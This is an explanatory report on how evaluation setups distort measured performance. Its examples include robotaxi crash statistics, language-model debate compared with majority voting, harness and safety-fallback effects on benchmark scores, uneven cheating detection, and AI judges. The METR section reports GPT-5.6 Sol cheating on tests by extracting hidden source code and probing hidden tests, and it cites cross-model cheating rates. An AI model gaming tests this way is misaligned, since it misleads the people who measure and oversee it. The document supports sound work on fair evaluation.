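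Operators also changed the mix of crashes that actually happened. They could do little when another driver hit a stopped car from behind, so nearly all the rear-end contacts were real. But the operators prevented nearly all the collisions with crossing or turning vehicles, which tend to be more dangerous. Of the 17 contacts with some expected risk of injury, 13 occurred only in simulation. Someone who looked only at the actual crashes would have concluded that the software's main problem was being hit from behind.

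These estimates depend on what the simulation assumes about other people. If the first replay finds no overlap, the simulation assumes everyone else behaves exactly as recorded, although someone might have been distracted at the wrong moment. If it finds an overlap, the model gives each person a single predictable response, whereas real reaction times vary. For the one simulated head-on collision, Schwall and colleagues assumed that a driver on the wrong side of the road was impaired or exhausted and would not have swerved. They acknowledge that some simulated collisions might never have happened and that the simulation may have missed others. The models are also Waymo's own, so outsiders cannot easily test how much the count of 27 would change under other assumptions.

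### Why takeover counts do not solve the problem

Counting every takeover as a software failure would be simpler but misleading, because Schwall and colleagues found no simulated contact after more than 99.9% of takeovers. At least 27 were followed by simulated contact, so there must have been more than 27,000 takeovers in total, or at least one every 230 miles or so. Only a tiny fraction were related to safety.

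The average distance between takeovers also depends on how readily the safety monitor intervenes. Suppose two companies use identical software, but one tells its monitors to take over whenever they feel unsure, which happens every 200 miles, and the other tells them to wait until a crash is imminent, which happens every 5,000 miles. The second company looks 25 times better by this measure, although its cars are probably more dangerous because its monitors have less time to react. If regulators or investors ranked companies this way, they would reward companies for telling monitors to wait.

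Definitions of a takeover also vary. Waymo's report counted every time the automation was switched off, while some California rules count only certain safety-related cases. Replaying the takeovers in simulation makes the results much less dependent on the definition, because an unnecessary takeover produces no simulated crash. This doesn't help with companies that do not publish the replays.

### Counting only the miles without a driver

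The most direct solution is to exclude supervised driving, which requires enough driverless miles. Waymo now has them. Its researchers compared 7.1 million rider-only miles with human benchmarks in 2024 and found 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury and 55% fewer police-reported crashes, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026). *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) extended the work to 56.7 million miles and found the largest reduction for collisions between vehicles at intersections. Supervised data could not have established this reduction, because operators had prevented most crashes of roughly this kind in 2019.

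By June 2026 the total was 271.3 million miles. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the human benchmark of 3.77. For crashes with a serious injury or death the reduction is 95%, or about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had 58. If we treat the human benchmark as exact, the interval for the 95% reduction is about 85% to 99%.

Waymo adjusts the injury benchmark upward because about 32% of injury crashes go unreported to the police. Without this correction, the reduction would still be about 74%. Waymo also adjusts the benchmark towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and excludes freeways.

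Waymo chose these methods and has an interest in the result, so the IIHS analysis is a valuable outside check, although it also relies on Waymo's mileage. Its 68% reduction averages very different results across cities. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* gives reductions of 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco, and a 4% increase in Austin, where the sample was small. The human benchmark covers each whole urban area, so Waymo may look worse in San Francisco partly because its cars spend more time on crowded streets.

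Critics quoted in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object that the average human-driven car is older and may have a distracted driver, so the comparison may mostly show the value of automatic emergency braking. The age of the cars seems to explain little of the difference. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles, in which injury claims were 92% lower than for all human-driven vehicles and 90% lower than for the latest models with modern driver assistance. An average crash rate does not address another criticism in the Infobae article, from Phil Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University, that company dashboards can serve as publicity and play down unusual cases, traffic jams and minor incidents.

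Tesla now restricts its figures in the same way, but with far fewer miles. In July it claimed "zero notable incidents" in its first 380,000 unsupervised miles. Live in the Future, a little-known website, calculated that a human driver would have had about a 35% chance of the same result. In October Tesla claimed no injuries in 3.1 million miles, and estimated that human drivers would have had 9.1 injury crashes over that distance. This would be much stronger evidence if it is correct. However, Motorhead found a driverless crash in NHTSA's files that put someone in hospital. One such crash would still be well below 9.1, if Tesla's estimate is accurate for the slow streets its cars use.

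A robotaxi with nobody inside may still have a person helping remotely. UA.News' *Five Tesla robotaxi crashes recorded during remote control* describes a letter in which Waymo told a US senator that its remote staff advise the software but do not drive. The one exception is a tool for moving a blocked car at up to 2 mph, which Waymo said it had used only in training. Tesla's remote operators do drive, and three of their five reported crashes happened after the company began running cars without monitors. Tesla does not disclose how often they take over, so nobody outside the company can tell how many crashes they prevented. According to Motorhead, two of Tesla's five reports mentioned a remote operator only in the written narrative, not in the field for the driver. Anyone who relied on that field would have attributed both crashes to the software.

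## Language models given extra checking passes

In many tests of language models, the same model does the added checking. It might criticise its own answer and try again, debate the question with copies of itself, or pass its answer to a second copy to verify. Researchers then compare the result with the same model answering once. The checked arm often scores higher, but it also runs the model more times, so the gain may not come from the criticism.

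The checked arm also gets more computation, usually counted in *tokens*, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. It gets more attempts at each question and sometimes outside information, such as whether the first answer was right. Each of these can raise a score even if the criticism is worthless.

### What five attempts are worth without review

Suppose a model is right 60% of the time on questions with two options. Evaluators ask it each question five times and take the answer that comes up at least three times. If the attempts are independent, the chance that this majority is right is

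10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.683

The three terms are the chances of exactly three, four and five right answers. Voting raises the score from 60% to 68.3% without any review. So a review pipeline that also makes five calls to the model and scores 68% shows no benefit from reviewing, even though it beats a single answer by 8 points.

The calculation changes if the errors are correlated, and copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. If all five answers were always identical, voting would not improve accuracy. If they were identical on a random half of the questions and independent on the rest, the vote would score 64.1%.

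Voting can also lower the score. Suppose the model is right 90% of the time on half the questions and 30% of the time on the other half, which still averages 60%. A majority vote among five answers raises accuracy to 99.1% on the first half but lowers it to 16.3% on the second, where most answers are wrong, so the overall score falls to 57.7%. *Think More or Read More?* (2026), a theoretical paper on token budgets, cites earlier work in which a mix of easy and hard questions keeps voting accuracy from rising steadily with the number of calls.

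A pipeline that scores 68% on that mixed set of questions would beat the vote by 10 points, which would be good evidence that reviewing helps. Evaluators therefore need to run the vote on the same model and questions, since they can't get the right baseline from the formula alone.

### Self-correction and debate in 2023

*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023) introduced a method in which several copies of a model propose answers, read each other's reasoning and try to agree. It reported better results than a single answer on six benchmarks. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, repeated the experiment on GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school maths problems, with three copies of GPT-3.5. They compared debate with majority votes among separate answers:

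| Responses per question | Debate | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | | 76.7% (single answer) |
| 3 | | 82.5% |
| 6 | 83.2% | 85.3% |
| 9 | 83.0% | 88.2% |

Debate beat a single answer by more than 6 points and slightly beat a vote among three answers, which was the original paper's baseline. It did worse than voting when both methods used the same number of responses. With nine responses each, the gap was 5.2 points, with an interval of roughly 2.5 to 7.9 if we treat the two results as separate samples. With six each, the gap was 2.1 points, which could be chance.

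Huang and colleagues also tested self-correction, in which a model answers, reviews its answer and then answers again. Earlier studies had found large gains, but they had used the answer key to stop the process as soon as the model was right. With the key, GPT-3.5's score rose from 75.9% to 84.3% on GSM8K and from 75.8% to 89.7% on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test. Using the key this way means the model keeps every right answer and gets another try at every wrong one. On questions with two options, a model could score 100% without any skill by switching to the other option whenever its first answer was wrong.

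Without the answer key, reviewing lowered accuracy. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell slightly on GSM8K, to 74.7% after two rounds, and fell to 38.1% on CommonSenseQA after one. On CommonSenseQA, the reviewer must have changed at least half of the right answers to wrong ones, and more if it also fixed some wrong answers. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% on a sample of 200 GSM8K problems.

The wording of the review request also affected the score. One round of review lowered Llama-2's GSM8K score from 62.0% to 43.5% when the request was to report any serious problems, but only to 58.0% when it was to verify the answer and explain.

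Unequal instructions can also favour the checked arm. On CommonGen-Hard, a writing task with set constraints, a published method had improved the score from 44.0% to 67.0% using seven model calls. Huang and colleagues noticed that the review instructions described the task more fully than the initial prompt. When they put the fuller description in the initial prompt, a single answer scored 81.8%, and adding self-correction lowered the score to 75.1%.

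These models are now several generations old, so their scores are weak evidence of how current systems perform. The problems with the comparisons do not depend on the models used, and later researchers have tested for the same problems with newer models.

### Matched comparisons in 2025 and 2026

*Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026), a survey, found that 46.4% of the debate systems it covers choose an answer by majority vote. Comparing such a system with a single answer therefore mixes the effect of discussion with the effect of voting.

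*Debate or Vote* (2025) separates the effects of voting and discussion and concludes that voting accounts for most of the gain. Voting without discussion raised the average score of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, from 72.1% to 76.9% across seven benchmarks. It raised a second model's average from 62.0% to 72.4%.

*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) tested 23 small models on four tasks. It compared a three-round debate among three copies of a model with a vote among nine independent answers from the same model, so both methods used nine responses. Debate did better than a single answer, but the vote did at least as well as debate, even though debate changed more answers from wrong to right than from right to wrong.

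Teams of different models overturned 63.7% of the wrong majorities from the first round, compared with 42.9% for teams of identical copies, as we would expect if different models share fewer mistakes. Almost all of the benefit came from the first exchange. In ten mixed teams, accuracy rose from 84.6% after one round to 87.2% after two and then stayed flat, so the later rounds used computation without improving accuracy.

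Counting responses is only a rough way to match budgets, because a response can be long or short. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, instead capped the number of tokens that each system could spend on reasoning. They used questions that require several linked facts, from two datasets called FRAMES and MuSiQue, and four models: Qwen3-30B, DeepSeek-R1-70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the debate arm, two copies answered, criticised each other and passed everything to a third step that chose the final answer. The table gives average accuracy:

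| Cap on reasoning tokens | Single pass | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 37.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 38.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 38.8% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 40.3% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 42.0% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 42.0% |

Debate clearly outperformed the single pass only at the 100-token cap, where neither system could reason usefully. At every larger cap, the single pass was slightly better on average, though the systems were almost level at the two largest.

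The two methods used different numbers of tokens under the same cap. On MuSiQue with a cap of 1,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote about 260 tokens of visible reasoning in a single pass and about 530 in a pipeline that divided the question into steps. The single pass still scored higher, at 33.1% against 28.7%, so the difference in token use strengthens the case against the pipeline here.

In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 scored 85.0% on one test with a single answer and 90.0% after a debate that used 14.6 times as many tokens. The same number of tokens could produce 14 separate answers, so the fair baseline for the debate's score is a vote among 14 separate answers.

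One model that reasons at length before answering changed between 2.2% and 6.1% of its answers in debates. Models of similar size without this reasoning changed 42% to 90% of theirs. A reasoning model may already do much of its reviewing within the first answer, which leaves a separate reviewer less to add.

Review still wins in some matched comparisons. *MADIAVE* (2025) used GPT-4o to infer product attributes that are only implied. With ten calls each, debate scored 87.91% and majority voting scored 86.69%, while a single answer scored 85.68%. Voting therefore explains almost half of debate's 2.2-point lead over a single answer, leaving 1.2 points. The comparison did not match tokens, and each debater has to read what the others wrote, which adds input tokens.

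Tran and Kiela found another exception on MuSiQue, where Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a cap of 5,000 tokens, scored 47.0% in a debate and 41.9% in a single pass. With instructions to consider ambiguities and several interpretations before answering, it scored 45.5% in a single pass. Most of debate's lead here may have come from getting the model to use more of its allowed tokens.

The evidence that voting works better than debate is fairly consistent for maths and general knowledge, but it comes mostly from small models and from larger ones released in 2025 or earlier. *Think More or Read More?* also mentions a matched study in which debate did better when each copy of the model had its own context (the text a model can take into account at once). When copies share a context, reading each other's answers leaves less room for reasoning.

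### Rereading and new information

Tran and Kiela give a theoretical reason to expect little from rereading. Let *Y* be the right answer, *C* everything a single model can see, and *M* the messages that copies of the model write to each other based on *C*. A standard result in information theory, the *data processing inequality*, says that

I(Y; M) ≤ I(Y; C)

Here *I* measures how much information one thing contains about another. The messages cannot contain more information about the answer than the material they came from, no matter how many times the copies exchange them.

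The inequality limits what an ideal reader could do, but real models do not use all the information in their context. When Tran and Kiela replaced 70% of the tokens in Qwen3's context with random ones, the pipeline that divided the question into steps did clearly better than a single pass. Rereading could help in the same way if the first pass missed something in the context, but it can't supply a fact that isn't there.

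Running a program, checking a proof or looking something up can give the reviewer information that was not in the original answer, such as the error message from a crash. The theoretical limit then no longer applies, and neither do the disappointing results for rereading. Tran and Kiela explicitly exclude tools from their study.

An evaluation that gives a model feedback from an external checker needs a baseline in which the model makes independent attempts until the checker accepts one. Suppose 60% of a model's attempted proofs are correct and a proof checker never makes a mistake. With up to five attempts, the model succeeds 1 - 0.4⁵ = 99.0% of the time without reading any criticism. For programs, suppose 60% of attempts are again correct, and the tests pass every correct program and catch 90% of the faulty ones. The same procedure then succeeds 93.2% of the time and takes about 1.6 attempts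 on average.

To show that it helps, a reviewer that studies each failed test and suggests a correction has to do better than this plain retrying with the same tests. If the pipeline with a reviewer also reaches 93%, the improvement comes from the tests. Correlated errors would again lower the baseline, because a model that misunderstands a problem may write five faulty programs in a row. An explanation of the failure can also help most in these cases.

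### GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses

The same reasoning applies to a *harness*, the software around a model that manages its instructions, memory and tools. One model's scores on the same benchmark on the same day can differ widely between harnesses. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for the model. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games that a player has to work out without instructions.

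The two harnesses differed in how they managed context, and neither added a reviewer. With the Standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. The Provider Adapter harness kept the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations, so the model could reuse earlier work.

The two headline scores also come from different settings for how much the model reasons. The table gives the score and the cost of the run at four of the six settings ARC Prize tested:

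| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

At maximum effort, changing the harness added 35.9 points. A larger budget cannot explain the gain, because the higher-scoring runs cost less. On games that Astra solved with both harnesses at the same setting, the adapter used 49% fewer tokens in total. Matching budgets would not have made the comparison fair. A fair comparison of two models has to give both the same setup, including the harness and any added reviewer.

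Many reports did not compare the models on the same harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how Astra's score of 99.9% was widely reported alongside the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, including in the outlet's own coverage. Sol's score came from the Standard harness and Astra's from a different one. When both models use the Standard harness, Astra's apparent lead falls from 92 points to 55.

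Sol's low score was partly due to the harness too. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that Sol did much better when it kept its reasoning and condensed long conversations. If its 7.8% also tripled, it would score about 23%, still far behind Astra.

ARC Prize will continue to report both kinds of score because the Standard harness compares models under one minimal interface, while the adapter measures what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. Neither is completely neutral. A shared interface can handicap a model designed to keep its reasoning, much as the rule against giving advice may have handicapped the doctors in the AMIE study. The adapter's scores are also all close to 100%, which leaves little room for one setting to look better than another.

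ARC Prize also tested Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, where it could write and run code. For one game, Astra built a program that compared its predictions with what happened. This check added new information, because the game's responses could contradict those predictions. ARC Prize attributes the PRO-LONG results to the model and its tools together, and notes that the people in its human baseline had no such tools.

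### Scores "with fallback"

Sometimes the check redirects a question to a different model. Artificial Analysis, which tests language models and publishes a composite score called the Intelligence Index, lists one entry as *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)*. "Max" is the reasoning effort setting. "With fallback" means that another Claude model may have answered some questions, because Anthropic's safety software screens requests and can redirect those it flags.

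When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Claude Fable 5 in June, it explained that requests that seemed potentially harmful could go to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. This happened in about 8% of the tasks in its index, mostly science questions. With Opus 5.5, most cybersecurity tasks go to Opus 4.8, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026). Blake (2026), in *Anthropic Opus 5.5 Cuts Price but Silently Reroutes Agents*, adds that some requests go to Opus 5 and that the software's response includes the name of the model that answered. Evaluators who do not record that name will miss the switch.

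If the classifier diverts a share *r* of the questions, the published score is

(1 - r) × A + r × B

where *A* is the main model's score on the questions it answers and *B* is the other model's score on the diverted ones. With *r* at 8% and a fallback model that does 20 points worse on the diverted questions than the main model would have, the score falls by 1.6 points. That can be enough to change a ranking. In the October version of its index, Artificial Analysis (2026) put Opus 5.5 one point ahead of GPT-6 Astra, 58 to 57. The 8% was for Fable 5, however, and need not hold for Opus 5.5.

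The effect can be far larger on a single test. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports two scores that the testing company Vals AI calculated for Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The score was 93.18% with fallback to Opus 4.8 and 55.56% with every refusal counted as a failure. Opus 4.8 must therefore have supplied about two fifths of the right answers behind the higher score. The lower score is also a poor measure of Fable 5's knowledge of science, because it includes questions that the model never saw and marks them wrong.

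Evaluators can also separate the tasks by which model did the work. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long computer-based tasks, the pass rate was 22.8% where Fable 5 worked alone, 17.6% where Opus 4.8 stepped in, and 22.0% overall. GPT-5.5 passed 23.8%. The first three rates imply that Opus 4.8 took part in about 15% of the tasks, but the same article says that Fable 5 refused about 35%, so the evaluators may have counted the two groups differently.

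A score with fallback is the right one for a customer who will use the model with its safeguards on. It is less suitable for comparing two models' abilities, especially if their classifiers flag different topics. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports index scores of 61 for Claude Opus 5 and 60 for Fable 5 with fallback. Questions about biology and chemistry triggered a fallback in Fable 5 but not in Opus 5, which could account for the one-point gap.

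Scores with fallback can also go out of date even when the model hasn't changed. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% in August. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 describes a temporarily wider safety margin on cybersecurity while the company works to reduce false alarms. Evaluators should therefore publish the date and the fallback rate with the score, and ideally the results for each model separately.

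### Baselines for a fair test

One comparison arm cannot account for everything that a reviewed model gets. The table lists what the evaluators would learn by comparing a five-call review pipeline with each of several alternatives:

| Comparison arm | What a lead for the review pipeline would show |
|---|---|
| One answer | Review and its extra resources help together |
| Vote among five answers | Review beats spending the same number of attempts on voting |
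| One long answer with the same token budget | Review beats more reasoning in a single pass |
| Placebo pass with the same number of tokens | The content of the criticism helps |
| Retrying with the same tests or proof checker | Review adds something beyond the outside information |

A *placebo pass* gives the model a similar amount of extra text and the same second chance to answer, but no criticism. It resembles the attention control in a therapy trial. For example, the model could answer a question, write a neutral restatement about as long as a typical critique, and then answer again. Without the second chance, the placebo would not account for changes the model makes simply because it was asked twice.

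A placebo can have effects of its own. Restating a question may help the model notice a detail, which would make the criticism look less useful than it is. Irrelevant filler may distract the model and have the opposite effect. Running both placebos would show how much the choice between them matters.

*The Cost of Consensus* comes close to this design for debate. In one arm, copies of the model read each other's answers, and in another, each copy reviewed only its own. On the test where debate reached 90.0%, the share of questions that at least one copy got right fell from 93.0% to 91.0% with debate and rose to 94.0% with isolated review. Some copies apparently gave up right answers after reading the others. Because the isolated arm still involved criticism, the comparison tests the effect of the exchange between copies but not the value of self-criticism. Isolated review also used fewer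 tokens, averaging 12,461 per question on a set of harder maths problems, compared with 22,346 for debate.

Evaluators also have to define "equal budget", because systems that make the same number of calls can differ in tokens, cost and time. Reporting all four measures is safer than matching one and ignoring the rest. Artificial Analysis (2026) began publishing cost, time and tokens per task in June, and the figures vary widely even between single models. Opus 5.5 generated 260 million tokens on the index version used for its listing, about three times the median for comparable models.

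A test would need about 11,700 questions in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as small as the one between debate and voting in *MADIAVE*. It would need fewer if both arms used the same questions.

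## Uneven review of test results, and AI judges that steer a system

The extra passes in the previous section changed a model's answers. Evaluators can also change a score after the answers are final, by rechecking which ones deserve credit. If they review one model's results more thoroughly than another's, two equally good models will get different scores. This is detection bias, and it can be large even when the evaluators make no mistakes in the cases they review.

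### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR summarises a model's ability as its *50% time horizon*, the task length at which a fitted curve predicts that the model will succeed half the time. The model attempts a set of software tasks, and the length of each task is the average time human testers took when they succeeded at it. The model's success rate usually falls as the tasks get longer. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that the horizon measures difficulty in human time, not how long the model can keep running.

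GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In others it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal what the hidden tests were checking. METR calculated the horizon under three rules:

| Treatment of detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
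|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | None given |

The drug regulators would call counting cheating as failure a composite strategy, and counting it as success a treatment policy strategy. The composite figure may understate the model's ability, since the model might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. If METR found all the cheating, the horizon of a model that could not cheat should lie between 11.3 and 270 hours.

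Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. The upper end of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded that the model was not far beyond the state of the art, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. OpenAI had the right to review and approve the post, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

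### When one model's runs get a closer search

Under METR's standard rule, a model's score depends on how much of its cheating the evaluators find. Let *h* be the share of tasks a model solves honestly, *c* the share it passes by cheating, and *s* the share of that cheating the evaluators detect. Its score is

h + c(1 - s)

Suppose two models each solve 50% of tasks honestly and pass another 20% by cheating. If evaluators find 90% of one model's cheating and 30% of the other's, and count what they find as failure, the models score 52% and 64%. The 12-point gap comes entirely from how much cheating the evaluators found. Reviewing one model more closely can also produce more false accusations, which would lower its score further.

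Searching equally hard for cheating by every model is fairer but may not be enough. If evaluators find half of all cheating, undetected cheating adds 20 percentage points to the score of a model that cheats on 40% of tasks, but only 5 to the score of one that cheats on 10%. Models seem to differ this much. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports results from CheatBench, a benchmark by the Center for AI Safety, on which the probability of cheating was 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 78% for Grok. Those rates may not hold on METR's tasks, because METR believes that prompts and the wording of instructions also affect how often models cheat.

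According to METR, GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest *detected* cheating rate of any public model it had tested with the same basic harness. The model may have cheated more than the others, but METR's access could also have contributed. OpenAI let METR read the model's raw reasoning, where cheating may be easier to spot, and an evaluator without such access to a rival model would probably detect less cheating. Differences in access therefore matter for comparisons such as the one in Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, which puts the 11.3-hour figure roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos.

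Evaluators could measure *s* by planting known examples of cheating in each model's transcripts and counting how many the search finds. They could also fix the bugs that the model exploited and rerun those tasks. The second method is more expensive, but it measures what the model does when it can't exploit those bugs, which none of the three scoring rules can recover.

METR also discards some of the human data, basing the length of a task only on successful attempts. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, an independent reanalysis by ErnestScribbler (2026), found that accounting for failed human attempts raises the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, presumably because a change in the human times affects old and new models similarly. Uneven detection of cheating affects some models more than others, so it could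 distort the trend as well as the horizons.

### An audit that looked only at failures

Evaluators sometimes search for errors that made a model look worse. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes such an audit. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real software problems, and a model solves one if its code passes hidden tests. OpenAI selected the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any flaw they reported.

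The audit found that 59.4% of the 138 problems had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions. In 35.5% the tests were too narrow. One problem's tests, for example, required a function name that the description never mentioned, so a correct solution using another name would fail. In 18.8% the tests were too wide and checked for features nobody had asked for. The other 5.1% had miscellaneous problems.

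The 59.4% is a share of the 138 problems the audit examined, which excluded the 362 that o3 solved consistently. It amounts to 82 problems, or 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. If nobody could legitimately pass those 82, the highest honest score would be 83.6%. The best published score was already 80.9%.

An audit of failures can turn a wrongly failed answer into a pass, but it can never turn a wrongly passed answer into a failure. Any correction to the score is therefore upwards. In this invented example, a model attempts 500 problems:

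| | Code is correct | Code is faulty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests | 360 | 40 | 400 |
| Failed the tests | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Total | 410 | 90 | 500 |

The model scores 80% on the tests, but its true score is 82%. If perfect reviewers check only the 100 failures, they find 50 correct answers that were marked wrong, and the score rises to 90%. This review increases the error from 2 points to 8, even though every correction is right. Reviewing only the passes would lower the score to 72%.

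Medical researchers call this problem *verification bias*. To find out how well a scan detects cancer, they compare it with a more reliable test such as a biopsy. Doctors are reluctant to take a biopsy from someone whose scan looks normal, so most biopsies are done on people with abnormal scans. Cancers the scan missed then go uncounted, so the scan seems to miss very few. In the table, a failed software test corresponds to an abnormal scan, and the engineers' review corresponds to the biopsy. The tests catch 50 of the 90 faulty programs, or 56%. A researcher who reviewed only the failures and assumed that every program that passed was correct would conclude that the tests catch 100%.

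Reviewing a random sample of the passes fixes this. If engineers check 40 of the 400 passes and find 4 faulty, they can estimate that about 40 of the 400 are faulty, which brings the score back to 82%. The interval would be wide, from about 72% to 87%. If they checked 200 passes and found 20 faulty, it would narrow to about 78% to 85%.

Auditing only one model's failures can also distort a comparison between models, even if evaluators remove the flawed problems from every model's score. Suppose models A and B each solve 80 of 100 problems. Reviewers examine the 20 that A failed and remove 10 as flawed. A now has 80 out of 90, or 88.9%. If B solved 5 of the removed problems, it now has 75 out of 90, or 83.3%. A leads by more than 5 points because nobody looked for flaws in the problems that B failed and A solved.

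After its audit, OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and advised other developers to do the same. It did not use the audit to raise anyone's score. It also looked for errors that inflate scores, by testing whether models had seen the answers during training. For every problem in the set, GPT-5 tried to get the original solution out of three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Each of them could reproduce at least some solutions or details of the problems. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and on one of them its reasoning contained details from the software's release notes. Those passes may be the coding equivalent of the missed cancers, but OpenAI does not estimate how many points they added.

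OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but NeuronFeed, a news site, reports that a later OpenAI audit found serious flaws in about 30% of that benchmark's 731 public tasks. This figure is a share of all the public tasks, so comparing it with the 59.4% does not show that the newer benchmark has half as many flaws.

### The same errors under a strict and a lenient judge

Software tests can't grade a medical note or a research proposal. METR has begun to include such work in its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and that METR's staff considered none of them useful. One company's software drafts notes for more than a million medical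 visits a week, too many for people to grade, so developers increasingly use an *AI judge*, a model that grades another system's output against stated criteria.

In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) measured how much the result depends on the judge. They ran 142 recorded or scripted medical consultations through three commercial AI scribes, which produced 565 notes. AI models searched the notes for possible errors, and AI judges then decided which ones were real in two further reviews. Under a strict instruction to reject a possible error if there was any defensible reason to, the judges found at least one error in 31.3% of the notes.

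The researchers then had one of the judges review 1,295 of the possible errors, from 115 notes, again under a lenient instruction to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected, even if it was minor. The model, the evidence and all the settings stayed the same.

| Judge | Instruction | Possible errors confirmed | Notes with a confirmed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
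| GPT-5.5 | Strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both, with a third model to break ties | Strict | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

Changing the instruction multiplied the number of confirmed errors by more than eight, while changing the model roughly doubled it. If a hospital reviewed one scribe strictly and another leniently, it would learn almost nothing about the scribes by comparing their error rates.

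Clinicians' judgements suggest that the strict standard misses real errors. A physician on the research team, who did not know what the judges had decided, upheld 20 of 21 confirmed errors but also considered all nine rejected ones in the sample genuine. An outside clinician upheld 12 of 12 confirmed errors and also considered all four rejected ones genuine. These rejected errors were chosen from those the judges rated as important, so the sample cannot show how many of the other rejections were wrong. It does suggest that 31.3% is too low by an ordinary clinical standard.

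Using the same judge for every product removes differences in strictness, but the choice of criteria can still affect the ranking. The scribes in this study had no access to patient records, and they often invented names and dates that a record would have supplied. When Fox and colleagues left out those two kinds of error, the overall rate fell to 24.8% and a different product ranked worst.

### A safety gain that halved with another judge

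A judge can also be stricter with one arm than with the other even when its instructions stay the same. Afrasyab (2026), in *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting*, tested a prompt that tells a model to list the evidence it has, list what is missing, and avoid a firm diagnosis if the evidence is insufficient. Four models each answered 300 medical questions with an ordinary prompt and with the new one. The measured outcome was "unsafe overconfidence", roughly a firm answer without enough evidence.

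According to the main judge, GPT-5.4-nano, unsafe answers fell from 49.3% to 24.7%, a reduction of 24.7 points before rounding. A second judge, Claude Sonnet 5, scored the same answers and found a reduction of 13.1 points. Of all the answers both judges scored, 1,147 were rated unsafe only by the main judge and 15 only by Sonnet. Physicians reviewed 46 of the answers that only the main judge had rated unsafe, and two of the physicians agreed with Sonnet every time. Afrasyab excluded a third physician's ratings from that review as unreliable.

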